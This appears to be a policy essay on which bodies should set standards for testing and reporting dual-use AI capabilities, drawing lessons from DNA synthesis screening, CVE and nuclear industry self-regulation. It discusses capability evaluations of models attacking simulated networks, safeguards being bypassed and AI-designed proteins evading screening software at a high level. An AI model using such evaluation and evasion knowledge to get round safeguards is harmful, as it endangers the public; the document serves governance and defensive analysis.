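# Which bodies should convene AI developers on standards for dual-use capabilities

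## What has to be agreed, and what a convening body does

A dual-use capability is something an AI model can do that has both legitimate uses and uses that could cause serious harm. The clearest cases are in computer security, biology and chemistry. A model that finds software flaws is useful both to firms that want to repair them and to criminals who want to break in, and laboratory advice that speeds up vaccine work can also help someone grow a pathogen. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They are made by a handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

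Frontier developers test their own models for dual-use capabilities, each under rules it wrote itself, and governments run tests too. They lack a capability standard, meaning an agreed way to define, test, grade or report such a capability. Which safeguards a developer must then add is a separate question, though the two are often addressed together. A convening body would have to bring the parties together, run the drafting, and publish and maintain the standard. Candidates include the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American security agencies, the Frontier Model Forum (an association of the developers), accredited standards committees, the European Commission, and an authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up.

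### Four separate agreements

The word "standard" covers at least four agreements here, and the parties could reach any one of them without the rest.

The most basic thing to agree on is a shared set of terms. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for reporting such capabilities, draws on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, many of whom independently complained that the current definitions were too vague. Even "dual-use" has two meanings. In US export rules it refers to goods with both commercial and military applications, while other writers use it for anything that can do both good and harm. The paper takes its own definition from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. That definition covers high performance at tasks that pose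 a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for instance by making it substantially easier for non-experts to make biological weapons. It depends largely on the words "serious" and "substantially" but doesn't quantify either.

A test method specifies the model's task and the tools, computing power and number of tries it is allowed. A capability threshold is the level at which extra testing, safeguards or notification is due. Anthropic based the first version of its policy, in September 2023, on if-then commitments of this kind, which require stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability level. Developers also have to agree on reporting, meaning who learns what about a capability, and when.

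Test methods, thresholds and reporting channels call for different kinds of authority. Engineers can work out a test method on technical grounds. A threshold also depends on a judgment about how much risk the public should bear, which experiments cannot settle, and a reporting channel may have to carry information that its users cannot lawfully publish. There is no strong reason to expect one organisation to be good at all three.

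### The developers' own levels

The thresholds that developers have published differ widely. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has been in force since July 2026.

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, lower level | "High": the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and to deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
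| Biology and chemistry, upper level | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or with laboratory equipment completes the full making of a regulated or novel biological agent unaided | The model can replace the scarce world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon |
| Cyber, lower level | "High": the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | No threshold in the policy's table |
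| Cyber, upper level | "Critical": the model writes working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | No threshold in the policy's table |

Google DeepMind has a third document, the Frontier Safety Framework, with levels of its own. The disagreement is plain enough between the other two.

On biology, the two companies' lower levels are similar, but OpenAI's novice has to create a threat, while Anthropic's also has to deploy it, which is a further and possibly harder step. The upper levels differ in kind. A model that could run laboratory equipment to synthesise a known, regulated pathogen without human intervention would be Critical under OpenAI's wording. Under Anthropic's it would seem to belong in the lower level, because the pathogen is not novel. The baselines also differ. OpenAI compares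 its novice with someone who has the tools of 2021, whereas Anthropic defines its specialist as one a team would need if it had only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic also ties its upper level to weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19, while OpenAI counts as severe any harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

Anthropic's table has no cyber row, so there is nothing to compare in cyber. OpenAI's experience with its Astra model also suggests that a written level is not enough to make developers' ratings agree. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessment, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September, after more tests,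 the company had concluded that Astra met the level, the first of its models to do so. A specialised successor, GPT-6 Cyber, received the same rating. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* lists the company's evidence: 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them new. But the definition of Critical requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and a reader could count the Linux results as 948 flaws or as one kernel. Another developer could therefore apply the definition to the same results and, in good faith, reach a lower grade.

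Developers also change their levels. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026, and the May revision changed the threshold for novel weapons, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026. Frequent revision is defensible while the science is young, but it means a buyer who compares two models released six months apart may be comparing models assessed under different rules, even when both come from one company.

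Anthropic concedes much of this in its policy. The company says that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. As a short-run remedy, it suggests that standards-setting organisations or auditors might review developers' safety arguments, so at least one of the companies that a standard would bind is open to such review.

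### Three successes in ten

Suppose the parties had agreed on terms and wanted only to establish whether a model can attack a company network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulation of such an attack called "The Last Ones". The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates this would take a human 20 hours.

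The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete run of the attack, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

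Ten attempts are too few for the 32-step result alone to establish that the newer version is better. The exact 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 7% to 65%, and a model with a true success rate anywhere in that range could plausibly have produced the result. For 6 in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%. The two intervals mostly overlap, and if both versions were equally able, a gap at least this wide would turn up by chance in about 37% of such comparisons (Fisher's exact test). The newer version probably is better, since it also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", that the earlier one had failed. To estimate a success rate near 30% to within ten percentage points either way, a tester would need about 80 attempts.

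Running that many attempts can take a lot of compute. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, a token being a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes, so 80 attempts could use 8 billion. It found that performance was still rising at that limit, which makes any budget partly arbitrary. In a separate set of shorter tasks, it capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with that cap, and all six without it. A low fixed budget is suitable for tracking a trend, but the largest budget that a serious attacker could afford is better for a threshold, because a low cap understates what the model can do.

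Test results also depend on whether the model's safeguards are on. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block them. A test with these safeguards off measures what the model can do, which matters if someone steals it or finds a way round the filters. A test with them on measures what an ordinary customer can extract. The AI Security Institute did not state in either post which condition applied. Its simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute limited its claim to small, weakly defended systems.

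The pass mark may matter most. If one complete success is enough, GPT-5.5 and both versions of Mythos Preview pass. If the model has to succeed more than half the time, only the newer Mythos Preview does. None of the three passes at 80%, the reliability level the institute uses in its work on trends. A mark that gave partial credit would change the ranking again, because Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model that never finished, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, against 22 for the April version of Mythos Preview. The right mark depends on the kind of attacker being considered. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who can try five times with no defender watching has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, while one who is exposed by the first failure has a 30% chance.

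So "the model can do this" has no single meaning until a standard fixes the number of attempts, the budget, the state of the safeguards and the pass mark. The standard would also have to specify the model version, since the score rose from 3 to 6 in a month with a newer checkpoint, and how hard the tester must try. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own practice and found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as running a task several times and keeping the best answer. The company judged the resulting risk to be low, but outsiders had little means of judging it because there was no common method to check against.

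### The 2024 proposal for reporting

A good measurement is of limited use if it stays inside the company that made it. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, started from this problem. They modelled their scheme on how the software industry handles security flaws, where the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor and a trusted intermediary before making it public.

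In their version, a "finder", who might work for the developer or be an independent researcher, reports evidence of a dangerous capability to the developer and to a coordinator, ideally inside the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to "defenders", mainly the agencies responsible for a given risk, supported by companies and outside experts. The aim is to give defenders time to prepare. For example, if a developer discovers before release that its model can break into a common type of industrial control system, defenders can use the model to find and repair the weak points first. This works only while malicious actors do not know of the capability or do not have access to a model that has it.

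The scheme works only if everyone in the chain means the same thing by "serious". O'Brien and colleagues therefore asked for a standard with a common language for reports and agreed thresholds for passing them upwards. Their model was the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed and the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses. It sorts software flaws by a few attributes, such as how easily an attacker could automate their use, to determine whether to track the flaw, attend to it, or act. O'Brien and colleagues preferred it to the better-known scoring system that rates a flaw's severity on a scale up to ten, which they considered subjective and too narrowly technical.

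They also saw that the borrowed approach could fail if people agreed on a category such as "high" but meant different things by it. One official might take a "high" capability to mean an expected ten deaths, and another a thousand or more. A standard would need to define each label with at least a rough order of magnitude.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommends NIST as the lead, with Carnegie Mellon's institute or the Frontier Model Forum as alternatives. The body of the paper adds MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The lead would work with developers, agencies and third parties such as independent testing groups. The argument for these choices is thin. O'Brien and colleagues made no explicit case for NIST as convener, though they thought highly of the AI expertise in the safety institute it housed. They wanted any other lead to work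 closely with that institute's consortium, which already had groups on capability evaluations and model security. They gave one reason for all the alternatives, which was that the work requires dealing with the private sector and these organisations have experience of that. This is a fair reason, but it gives no basis for choosing between a university institute and an association of the companies whose reports the standard would govern. It also doesn't address the international side, and the think tank's summary page for the paper limits the proposal to US companies, US law and the US government.

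### The convener's job

A convening body first chooses who takes part, and that choice shapes much of what follows. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to include the departments of energy and homeland security, the developers, and evaluation groups such as METR and the UK institute. That list is strong on testing but has no obvious place for the hospitals, banks and power companies that an attack would hit, or for the firms that buy the models.

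Drafting comes next, and the convener has more influence at this stage than its title suggests, because whoever writes the first draft decides which questions the others argue about. If the first draft of a network-attack test sets a budget of 2.5 million tokens, anyone who wants 100 million has to argue for it. The convener can let a participant write the draft, usually a developer, or employ its own staff to write it.

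Further experiments will settle the technical disputes, but to decide whether a threshold should be ten deaths or a thousand, the convener needs a procedure, whether a vote, a rule of near-unanimity, or a decision by its own leadership. Formal standards organisations publish their rules on openness, balance, due process and appeal, and a document they adopt under such rules is called a consensus standard. The right of appeal matters most to whoever lost the argument, often a small company or a critic without a seat.

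Publishing a test would be routine in most industries, but a full description of a test for biological weapons capabilities could teach a malicious reader something dangerous. Test tasks that appear online may also end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then score well because it has already seen them. A convener will probably have to publish the method, withhold the tasks, and persuade outsiders to trust tasks they cannot inspect.

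The standard needs revising for as long as models improve. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks in the AI Security Institute's shorter suite every time, even under the low cap, and the institute was already building harder ones. If a convener had money for only one edition and no staff to maintain it, every frontier model would soon pass its test.

### Six tests for a convener

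The job suggests six tests for anyone who wants it.

1. Technical knowledge: whether the body's own people could design something like the 32-step attack, and would notice if a participant proposed a weak version of it.
2. Access, both to models before release, with safeguards off where the test requires it, and to secret information. Governments hold classified material on weapons that no company can see.
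3. Independence from those bound, in funding, staff and votes.
4. Speed, in the first edition and in every revision.
5. Breadth of participation. Smaller developers, buyers, outside researchers and other countries all have a stake, and a standard that they had no part in may not travel far.
6. Means of getting the standard followed, whether law, government purchasing, conditions of membership or the embarrassment of a public refusal.

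No body is likely to do well on all six, because several of them conflict, starting with knowledge and independence. Frontier developers have much of the expertise and all of the unreleased models. A convener that keeps its distance from them risks writing a standard that fails to reflect how the models work, but one that borrows their staff may set thresholds that no current product crosses.

The more participants a convening body includes, the harder it is to give them all access to sensitive information. Each one could leak it, so an agency that shares classified weapons data will want a small, vetted group. Those left out then have to take the result on trust, even though its legitimacy depends on their agreement.

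Including more participants also slows the work. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. It does not offer this as a forecast, and its later results exceeded the trend. If that pace held, the length would double five times during a two-year drafting process, a roughly thirtyfold increase. A small group could keep up more easily, but it could also quickly set the wrong threshold with nobody present to object.

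The power to compel developers can also make it harder to get access to what they know. O'Brien and colleagues found that several kinds of finders already have reasons not to report to government, and a developer that expects a penalty has another reason to test narrowly and write little down. A voluntary forum may learn more, but it may be unable to act on what it learns if a company is unwilling to cooperate.

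## Gene synthesis and software vulnerabilities

Makers of synthetic DNA have run a voluntary forum of this kind since 2009. A customer sends one of these firms a genetic sequence as text, and the firm builds the molecule and mails it. Nearly all orders are for ordinary research, but someone could also use the service to obtain part of a pathogen. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA to a London flat. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), published by EBRC, an American association of bioengineers, traces much of the later interest in screening orders to that purchase.

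By then the software industry had sent reports of dangerous software flaws through a university centre for nearly two decades. People outside government wrote the working rules in both fields, and both have since had problems that a convener of capability standards could also expect.

### Five firms and a protocol

In November 2009 the five largest suppliers of synthetic genes (Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies) formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. They agreed on a Harmonized Screening Protocol and promised to apply it to every gene order (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism*, 2009). According to the founders' announcement, members compare the complete sequence of each order with the consortium's own database of regulated pathogens and with at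 least one international sequence database (Bionity, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*). Members also check who the customer is.

The firms acted partly to ensure that any later government requirements would be well reasoned, according to a 2026 review, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The first federal guidance came afterwards, in 2010, from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), according to IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) describes the consortium's protocol as closely mirroring the HHS guidance, but the firms probably did not copy the first edition from it, since that edition came earlier. In ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, one of the founders describes more than three years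 of consultation with the FBI and the Departments of Homeland Security and State, so officials probably knew most of the protocol before they wrote their guidance.

The member firms were stricter than the guidance where the two differed. The guidance asked suppliers to screen double-stranded DNA longer than 200 base pairs, while the firms screened every gene order and used a wider list of controlled pathogens than the American one.

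Acting first gave the firms considerable influence. Once the big suppliers had a working procedure, a department with no power to compel them could hardly ask for something very different. Frontier developers who wrote the first capability standard would have the same advantage. Updates were also slow. The consortium made minor edits to its early text in 2017, added a promise not to make smallpox sequences, and then left it unchanged until the mid-2020s. HHS did not update its guidance until 2023. Those intervals were tolerable for a rule about matching sequences to a list but would be far too long for a test of frontier models.

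### Non-members and the cost of screening

The consortium's founders claimed to hold 80% of the market for synthetic DNA. Integrated DNA Technologies, speaking for the consortium before a US presidential commission on bioethics, put the figure at about 80% of worldwide capacity, according to Technology Networks' *IDT Presents at Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues*. IFP puts it at roughly 80% of the industry. Membership grew from five firms to 23 by 2022. The 80% figure looks like an old estimate that the firms made and others repeated, though new suppliers may have entered the market at just the pace that kept the share constant. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* claims only that members hold a majority of the global market.

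Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it is a poor measure of safety, because a malicious customer needs only one supplier. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34% and points out that a single lax firm can defeat the whole scheme. The 34% is a share of companies, so it isn't comparable with the consortium's share of sales, but the number of companies may matter more to someone looking for a gap. A capability standard has the same weakness if one capable developer stays out, especially if that developer publishes its model's weights.

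Membership also costs money. Software does the first comparison, but a specialist has to review each flagged order, and *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* identifies that labour as a commercial disadvantage for firms that screen. The disadvantage grows as DNA gets cheaper. If screening costs a firm an average of $2 per order, that is 1% of a $200 order but 10% of a $20 one, and a rival that doesn't screen can charge $2 less.

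This helps to explain why companies that began by hoping to shape regulation later asked for more of it. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the entire US market. An open letter of June 2026, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), called for mandatory screening, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported it, according to ChinaTalk. Companies that follow a voluntary rule can end up lobbying for a binding one because they want competitors to bear the same cost. Regulatory capture is a less attractive explanation. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists it among the challenges, and a procedure that large firms already follow could keep small ones out if the law copied it wholesale.

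Membership is also weak evidence of current performance. A supplier must demonstrate its screening to join, but EBRC found that the consortium did not require retesting. Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of the 38 suppliers it tried had shipped disguised fragments of a pandemic influenza virus. The funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by people posing as attackers (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

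They also want disclosures not to reveal which suppliers might let a bad actor's order through. That is sensible, but it removes the embarrassment that might push a weak supplier to improve. A body that tests AI models would likewise have to choose whether to name the developers whose safeguards failed.

### From guidance to a condition of funding

For most of this period, governments only advised suppliers. More than 50 countries have export controls that effectively require suppliers to know what they are sending abroad. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* identifies these controls as the main enforcement mechanism in most places, but they don't cover domestic sales.

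According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the White House science office issued a framework in April 2024 that required anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers attested to their own compliance. The advocacy group ARI argued in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that this had allowed dangerous gaps, and asked for audits and adversarial tests.

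On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the science office to ask whether a new version existed. Officials released one on 5 November 2026, 18 months after the order. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the new terms. The table compares them with the earlier rules.

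| Rule | Who has to follow it | What suppliers screen | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium protocol, 2009 | Members, by their own choice | Every gene order | Demonstration on joining, with no later test required |
| HHS guidance, 2010 | Nobody; it is advice | Double-stranded DNA over 200 base pairs | No check |
| Federal framework, 2024 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, through their choice of supplier | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides in an order, with a stricter rule due in October 2026 | Suppliers' own statements |
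| National policy, 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, through their choice of supplier | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more | NIST tests the screening software and the suppliers |

The new policy keeps the firms' basic practice of comparing the sequence and checking the customer. The government added outside testing and a penalty. A researcher who breaches the policy can immediately lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, and benchtop machines must not run any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

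The rule doesn't cover private laboratories that receive no federal money, or suppliers that serve only those laboratories. A later president could withdraw it. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the money will arrive in time, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, which relays reporting by the journal *Science*. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins adds that the policy applies only to newly sold machines, not to the many already in laboratories. The rule takes full effect in October 2027. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could extend screening to the private market. Britain is considering its own legislation, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

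The private protocol did make later agreement easier. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compared the consortium's updated version with a new international standard, British guidance and the 2024 US framework, and found that they agreed on five main points, including that suppliers should verify every customer's identity. The industry already had a common practice when governments wanted one, but it had no way to make anyone outside the consortium follow it, and the state took fifteen years to provide a partial one.

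### A flaw in the screening software

In October 2025, a study in *Science* found that some protein sequences redesigned with AI could get past suppliers' screening software. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes the tests as entirely computer-based. The researchers did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous, so the study is evidence of a gap in the software but provides little information about how easily anyone could exploit it.

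The way the researchers handled their result is more useful here than the result itself. Led by a team at Microsoft, they privately warned screening firms and US officials, and the firms wrote and released fixes before the paper appeared. The sensitive data went to a non-profit that decides who may see them, so other scientists can check the work without the files being public. No law required any of this. It worked because only a few firms had to make the fix, they knew one another, and they all benefited from working software. A developer whose model shows a new biological capability may have much less to gain from telling its rivals.

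### The 45-day deadline

Biologists borrowed from software security the routine of warning privately, then repairing the flaw, then publishing. One of the oldest institutions in software security is the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student had released, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet, and the people trying to stop it had no agreed place to call. The US Defense Department's research agency paid the institute to provide one.

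Coordinated disclosure grew out of this. Someone who finds a flaw normally tells the company that makes the software. If the company doesn't answer, or if several companies' products have the same flaw, the finder can take it to the centre. Its staff check the report, work out which vendors' products are affected and privately send those vendors the technical details. The vendors prepare repairs, and the centre passes questions between them and the finder. Forty-five days after the first report, the centre by default publishes a description of the flaw and of what users can do about it, whether or not a repair exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair depends on something slow, such as a change to a technical standard that many products share.

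The arrangement depends on the deadline. Without one, a vendor that didn't want to pay for a repair could keep the finder quiet for years while its customers stayed exposed. Immediate publication, however, would give attackers a head start. The 45-day limit has no experimental basis, and 30 or 60 days might work as well, but everyone knows the limit in advance and the centre applies it to large and small vendors alike.

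Rivals probably trusted a university with this because the centre sold no competing product and could not fine anyone. Vendors also had to share a secret only with the centre and with other companies that had the same problem, and a vendor that leaked or refused to cooperate could expect worse treatment in the next case. Over the years the centre built up a record that companies could judge, which a new convener would lack. The centre's funding was more awkward, since a defence ministry that pays for repairs may also have uses for unrepaired flaws.

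In 2023 the institute extended this work with an AI Security Incident Response Team, which takes reports of flaws in AI systems and attacks on them, and coordinates the response. The team is suited to handling defects, such as an input that makes a model reveal private data. A model that writes working exploits has no defect in that sense, because it is doing what its developer trained it to do. The team is therefore an obvious place to start for incident reports, but it has only part of what it would need to handle capability reports.

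### One funder for the CVE catalogue

Vendors, finders and defenders also need a common name for each flaw. Since 1999 MITRE has provided one through Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives every disclosed flaw its own number. *CVE* (Rijo, 2026) reports 321 entries in the first year and more than 300,000 now. The most basic agreement that AI developers lack is a shared set of terms, and CVE is close to that for software flaws. A CVE number establishes only that two people are talking about the same flaw, not how bad it is or who must repair it. Security teams around the world have built their tools on CVE.

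The US government pays for the CVE program. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that this funding would run out the next day. The cybersecurity agency CISA extended MITRE's contract late that night (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). The contract was worth $57.8 million, and the extension ran for 11 months, to March 2026 (The Record, *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*).

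The scare set off a dispute over who should own the catalogue. A new CVE Foundation announced itself within a day. Its press release, which Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) quotes, described long-standing concern on the programme's board that a resource the whole world relied on was "tied to a single government sponsor". But CISA's roadmap later that year rejected privatisation, and a senior official called the near-lapse a "workflow issue" with contract paperwork, as CPO Magazine reported. He may well have been right about the cause, but that would mean a clerical delay can shut down the catalogue even if nobody wants it gone.

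CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (March 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the programme appeared to have become a protected line in the agency's budget. According to a daily.dev summary of the report, published under the same title, the contract remains opaque even to members of the programme's board. The summary also mentions a vulnerability database that the European Union launched in the meantime. A second database is reasonable insurance, but it brings back some of the problem CVE was meant to solve, because the same flaw may now have two names.

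The CVE program now faces a rising number of entries as well as strained funding. It had added more than 67,000 in 2026 by 18 September, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026), which attributes part of the rise to AI models that find flaws. That is about 257 a day, so every 30 hours the catalogue adds as many entries as its 1999 list contained. Capability reporting could also receive too many submissions, which O'Brien and colleagues expected if companies sent in everything for fear of liability.

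In September 2026, CISA published a plan to improve CVE records. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found experts who liked its aims but doubted its substance. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, complained that a large and growing share of new records lacked a machine-readable name for the affected product. Caitlin Condon of the security firm VulnCheck noted that CISA could already measure many of the plan's proposed indicators but did not publish the results. A neutral list needs steady editorial work as well as a secure budget, and a sponsor that is cutting its own staff may not be able to provide either.

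### What makes a capability harder to specify

Two firms can run the same DNA sequence through their software and compare the results, and another engineer can reproduce a software flaw in the same version of the program. But a model's capability is a matter of degree, as the UK institute's network test showed, so a developer and a coordinator could disagree in good faith about whether there was anything to report.

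DNA screening has already met a mild form of this problem. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers were due to start catching sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, including ones that resemble nothing on a government list, from 13 October 2026. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on how to do this had still not come out eleven days before that date. An industry association could organise matching against a list, which is clerical work. But predicting function takes scientific judgment, and the rule-writers fell behind on that even though they were working from a fixed text. Nearly every part of a capability standard requires the same kind of judgment.

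A patch can remove a software flaw without changing the rest of the program, but a developer cannot remove a model's skill at attacking networks and keep its skill at defending them, because they are largely the same skill. The developer can instead restrict who uses the model while defenders prepare, though their preparation may take far longer than 45 days.

The 2024 proposal named the Software Engineering Institute as an alternative to NIST for the role of convener. The institute knows computer security well, has decades of practice at keeping competitors' information confidential, and is not controlled by any frontier developer. It has no comparable standing in biology. It also depends on the US Defense Department, much as CVE depends on CISA, and other governments may hesitate to send it reports about their own companies' models. It is best suited to the narrower role of channeling reports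 of new cyber capabilities, because its existing contacts at software vendors are the people who would need the warning.

Even there, the centre would lose much of its leverage. Vendors act because the centre will publish on a known date, and publication helps users protect themselves. Publishing the news that a model can break into a common type of controller might still work that way, if the operators can do something about it. But the details of a biological capability would help an attacker and hardly anyone else, so the centre could not credibly threaten to publish them, and developers could delay acting.

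## Nuclear operators, oil companies and chemical makers

A private safety body can pressure companies without publishing anything about them. The operators of American nuclear power plants set one up in 1979, and it keeps its findings on each plant secret. Oil companies and chemical makers also tried to govern their own safety after disasters, with poorer results. The differences give some idea of what a similar body for AI developers would need.

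### Grades in a closed room

In 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict government rules, but it also told the industry to set and police its own standards. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Members of the inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill wanted to know whether oil companies could copy INPO's methods. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) describes those methods in detail. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

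INPO inspects each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing up their findings. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies and look at how the plant learns from its mistakes. INPO avoids checklists because it thinks they encourage people to tick boxes. It also matches the industry's salaries so that it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect, which government inspectorates often find hard to do. The utilities pay for this in proportion to the number of reactors they own. The budget for 2010 was $99 million.

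Each site receives a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites get a 1 and most of the rest get a 2. Once a year INPO's president gathers the 26 chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it to the group. At the wider conference dinner, INPO announces only the plants with the top grade. Because the public never sees the grades, plant managers have less reason to hide problems from the inspectors. A chief executive still has to face the 25 people whose opinion probably matters most to him.

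The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Utilities insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose staff can look at the grades and charge well-graded plants less. The insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and no utility has ever tried to leave INPO. Finally, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year to discuss trends and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants.

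### Peach Bottom

According to *Changing Business as Usual*, INPO earned its reputation at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that the NRC closed in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. The commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the closure. According to documents from the time, INPO played a smaller part in the closure and a large part in what followed.

The president of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant, forwarded to the NRC a long letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written to the company's board (Austin 1988). In it, Pate listed his earlier warnings. INPO found declining performance in December 1984. It returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. In October 1986 the grade improved to a 4. Between inspections Pate wrote to the company's chief executive and met him privately. Senior NRC officials also told the chief executive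 they were concerned. The company drew up improvement plans, but the problems persisted.

The plant closed because of a tip. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional, and the operators resented them. The engineers reported what they saw to the company's management and, when that failed, to the NRC. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that its regional office received the information on 24 March 1987. A week later the NRC gave the company 36 hours to shut down the one unit still running, having found that control room staff had periodically slept or been inattentive for at least five months.

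So for more than two years INPO's inspections, grades and private meetings had not been enough to fix the plant. The spill commission said that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom stayed open for 15 months after its first 5. INPO may have adopted that practice later, or the commission may have been describing how the system is meant to work.

INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. At the company's request, it formed a panel of five industry figures to advise on the recovery. In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a plan that largely blamed the operators, and Pate told a committee of the board that the changes were unlikely to last because nothing fundamental had changed at head office. INPO inspected the plant again in September and gave it another 5. When Pate asked to see the company's internal investigation, its chief operating officer resisted and agreed only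 after a long telephone call. In January 1988 Pate asked the company to show his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

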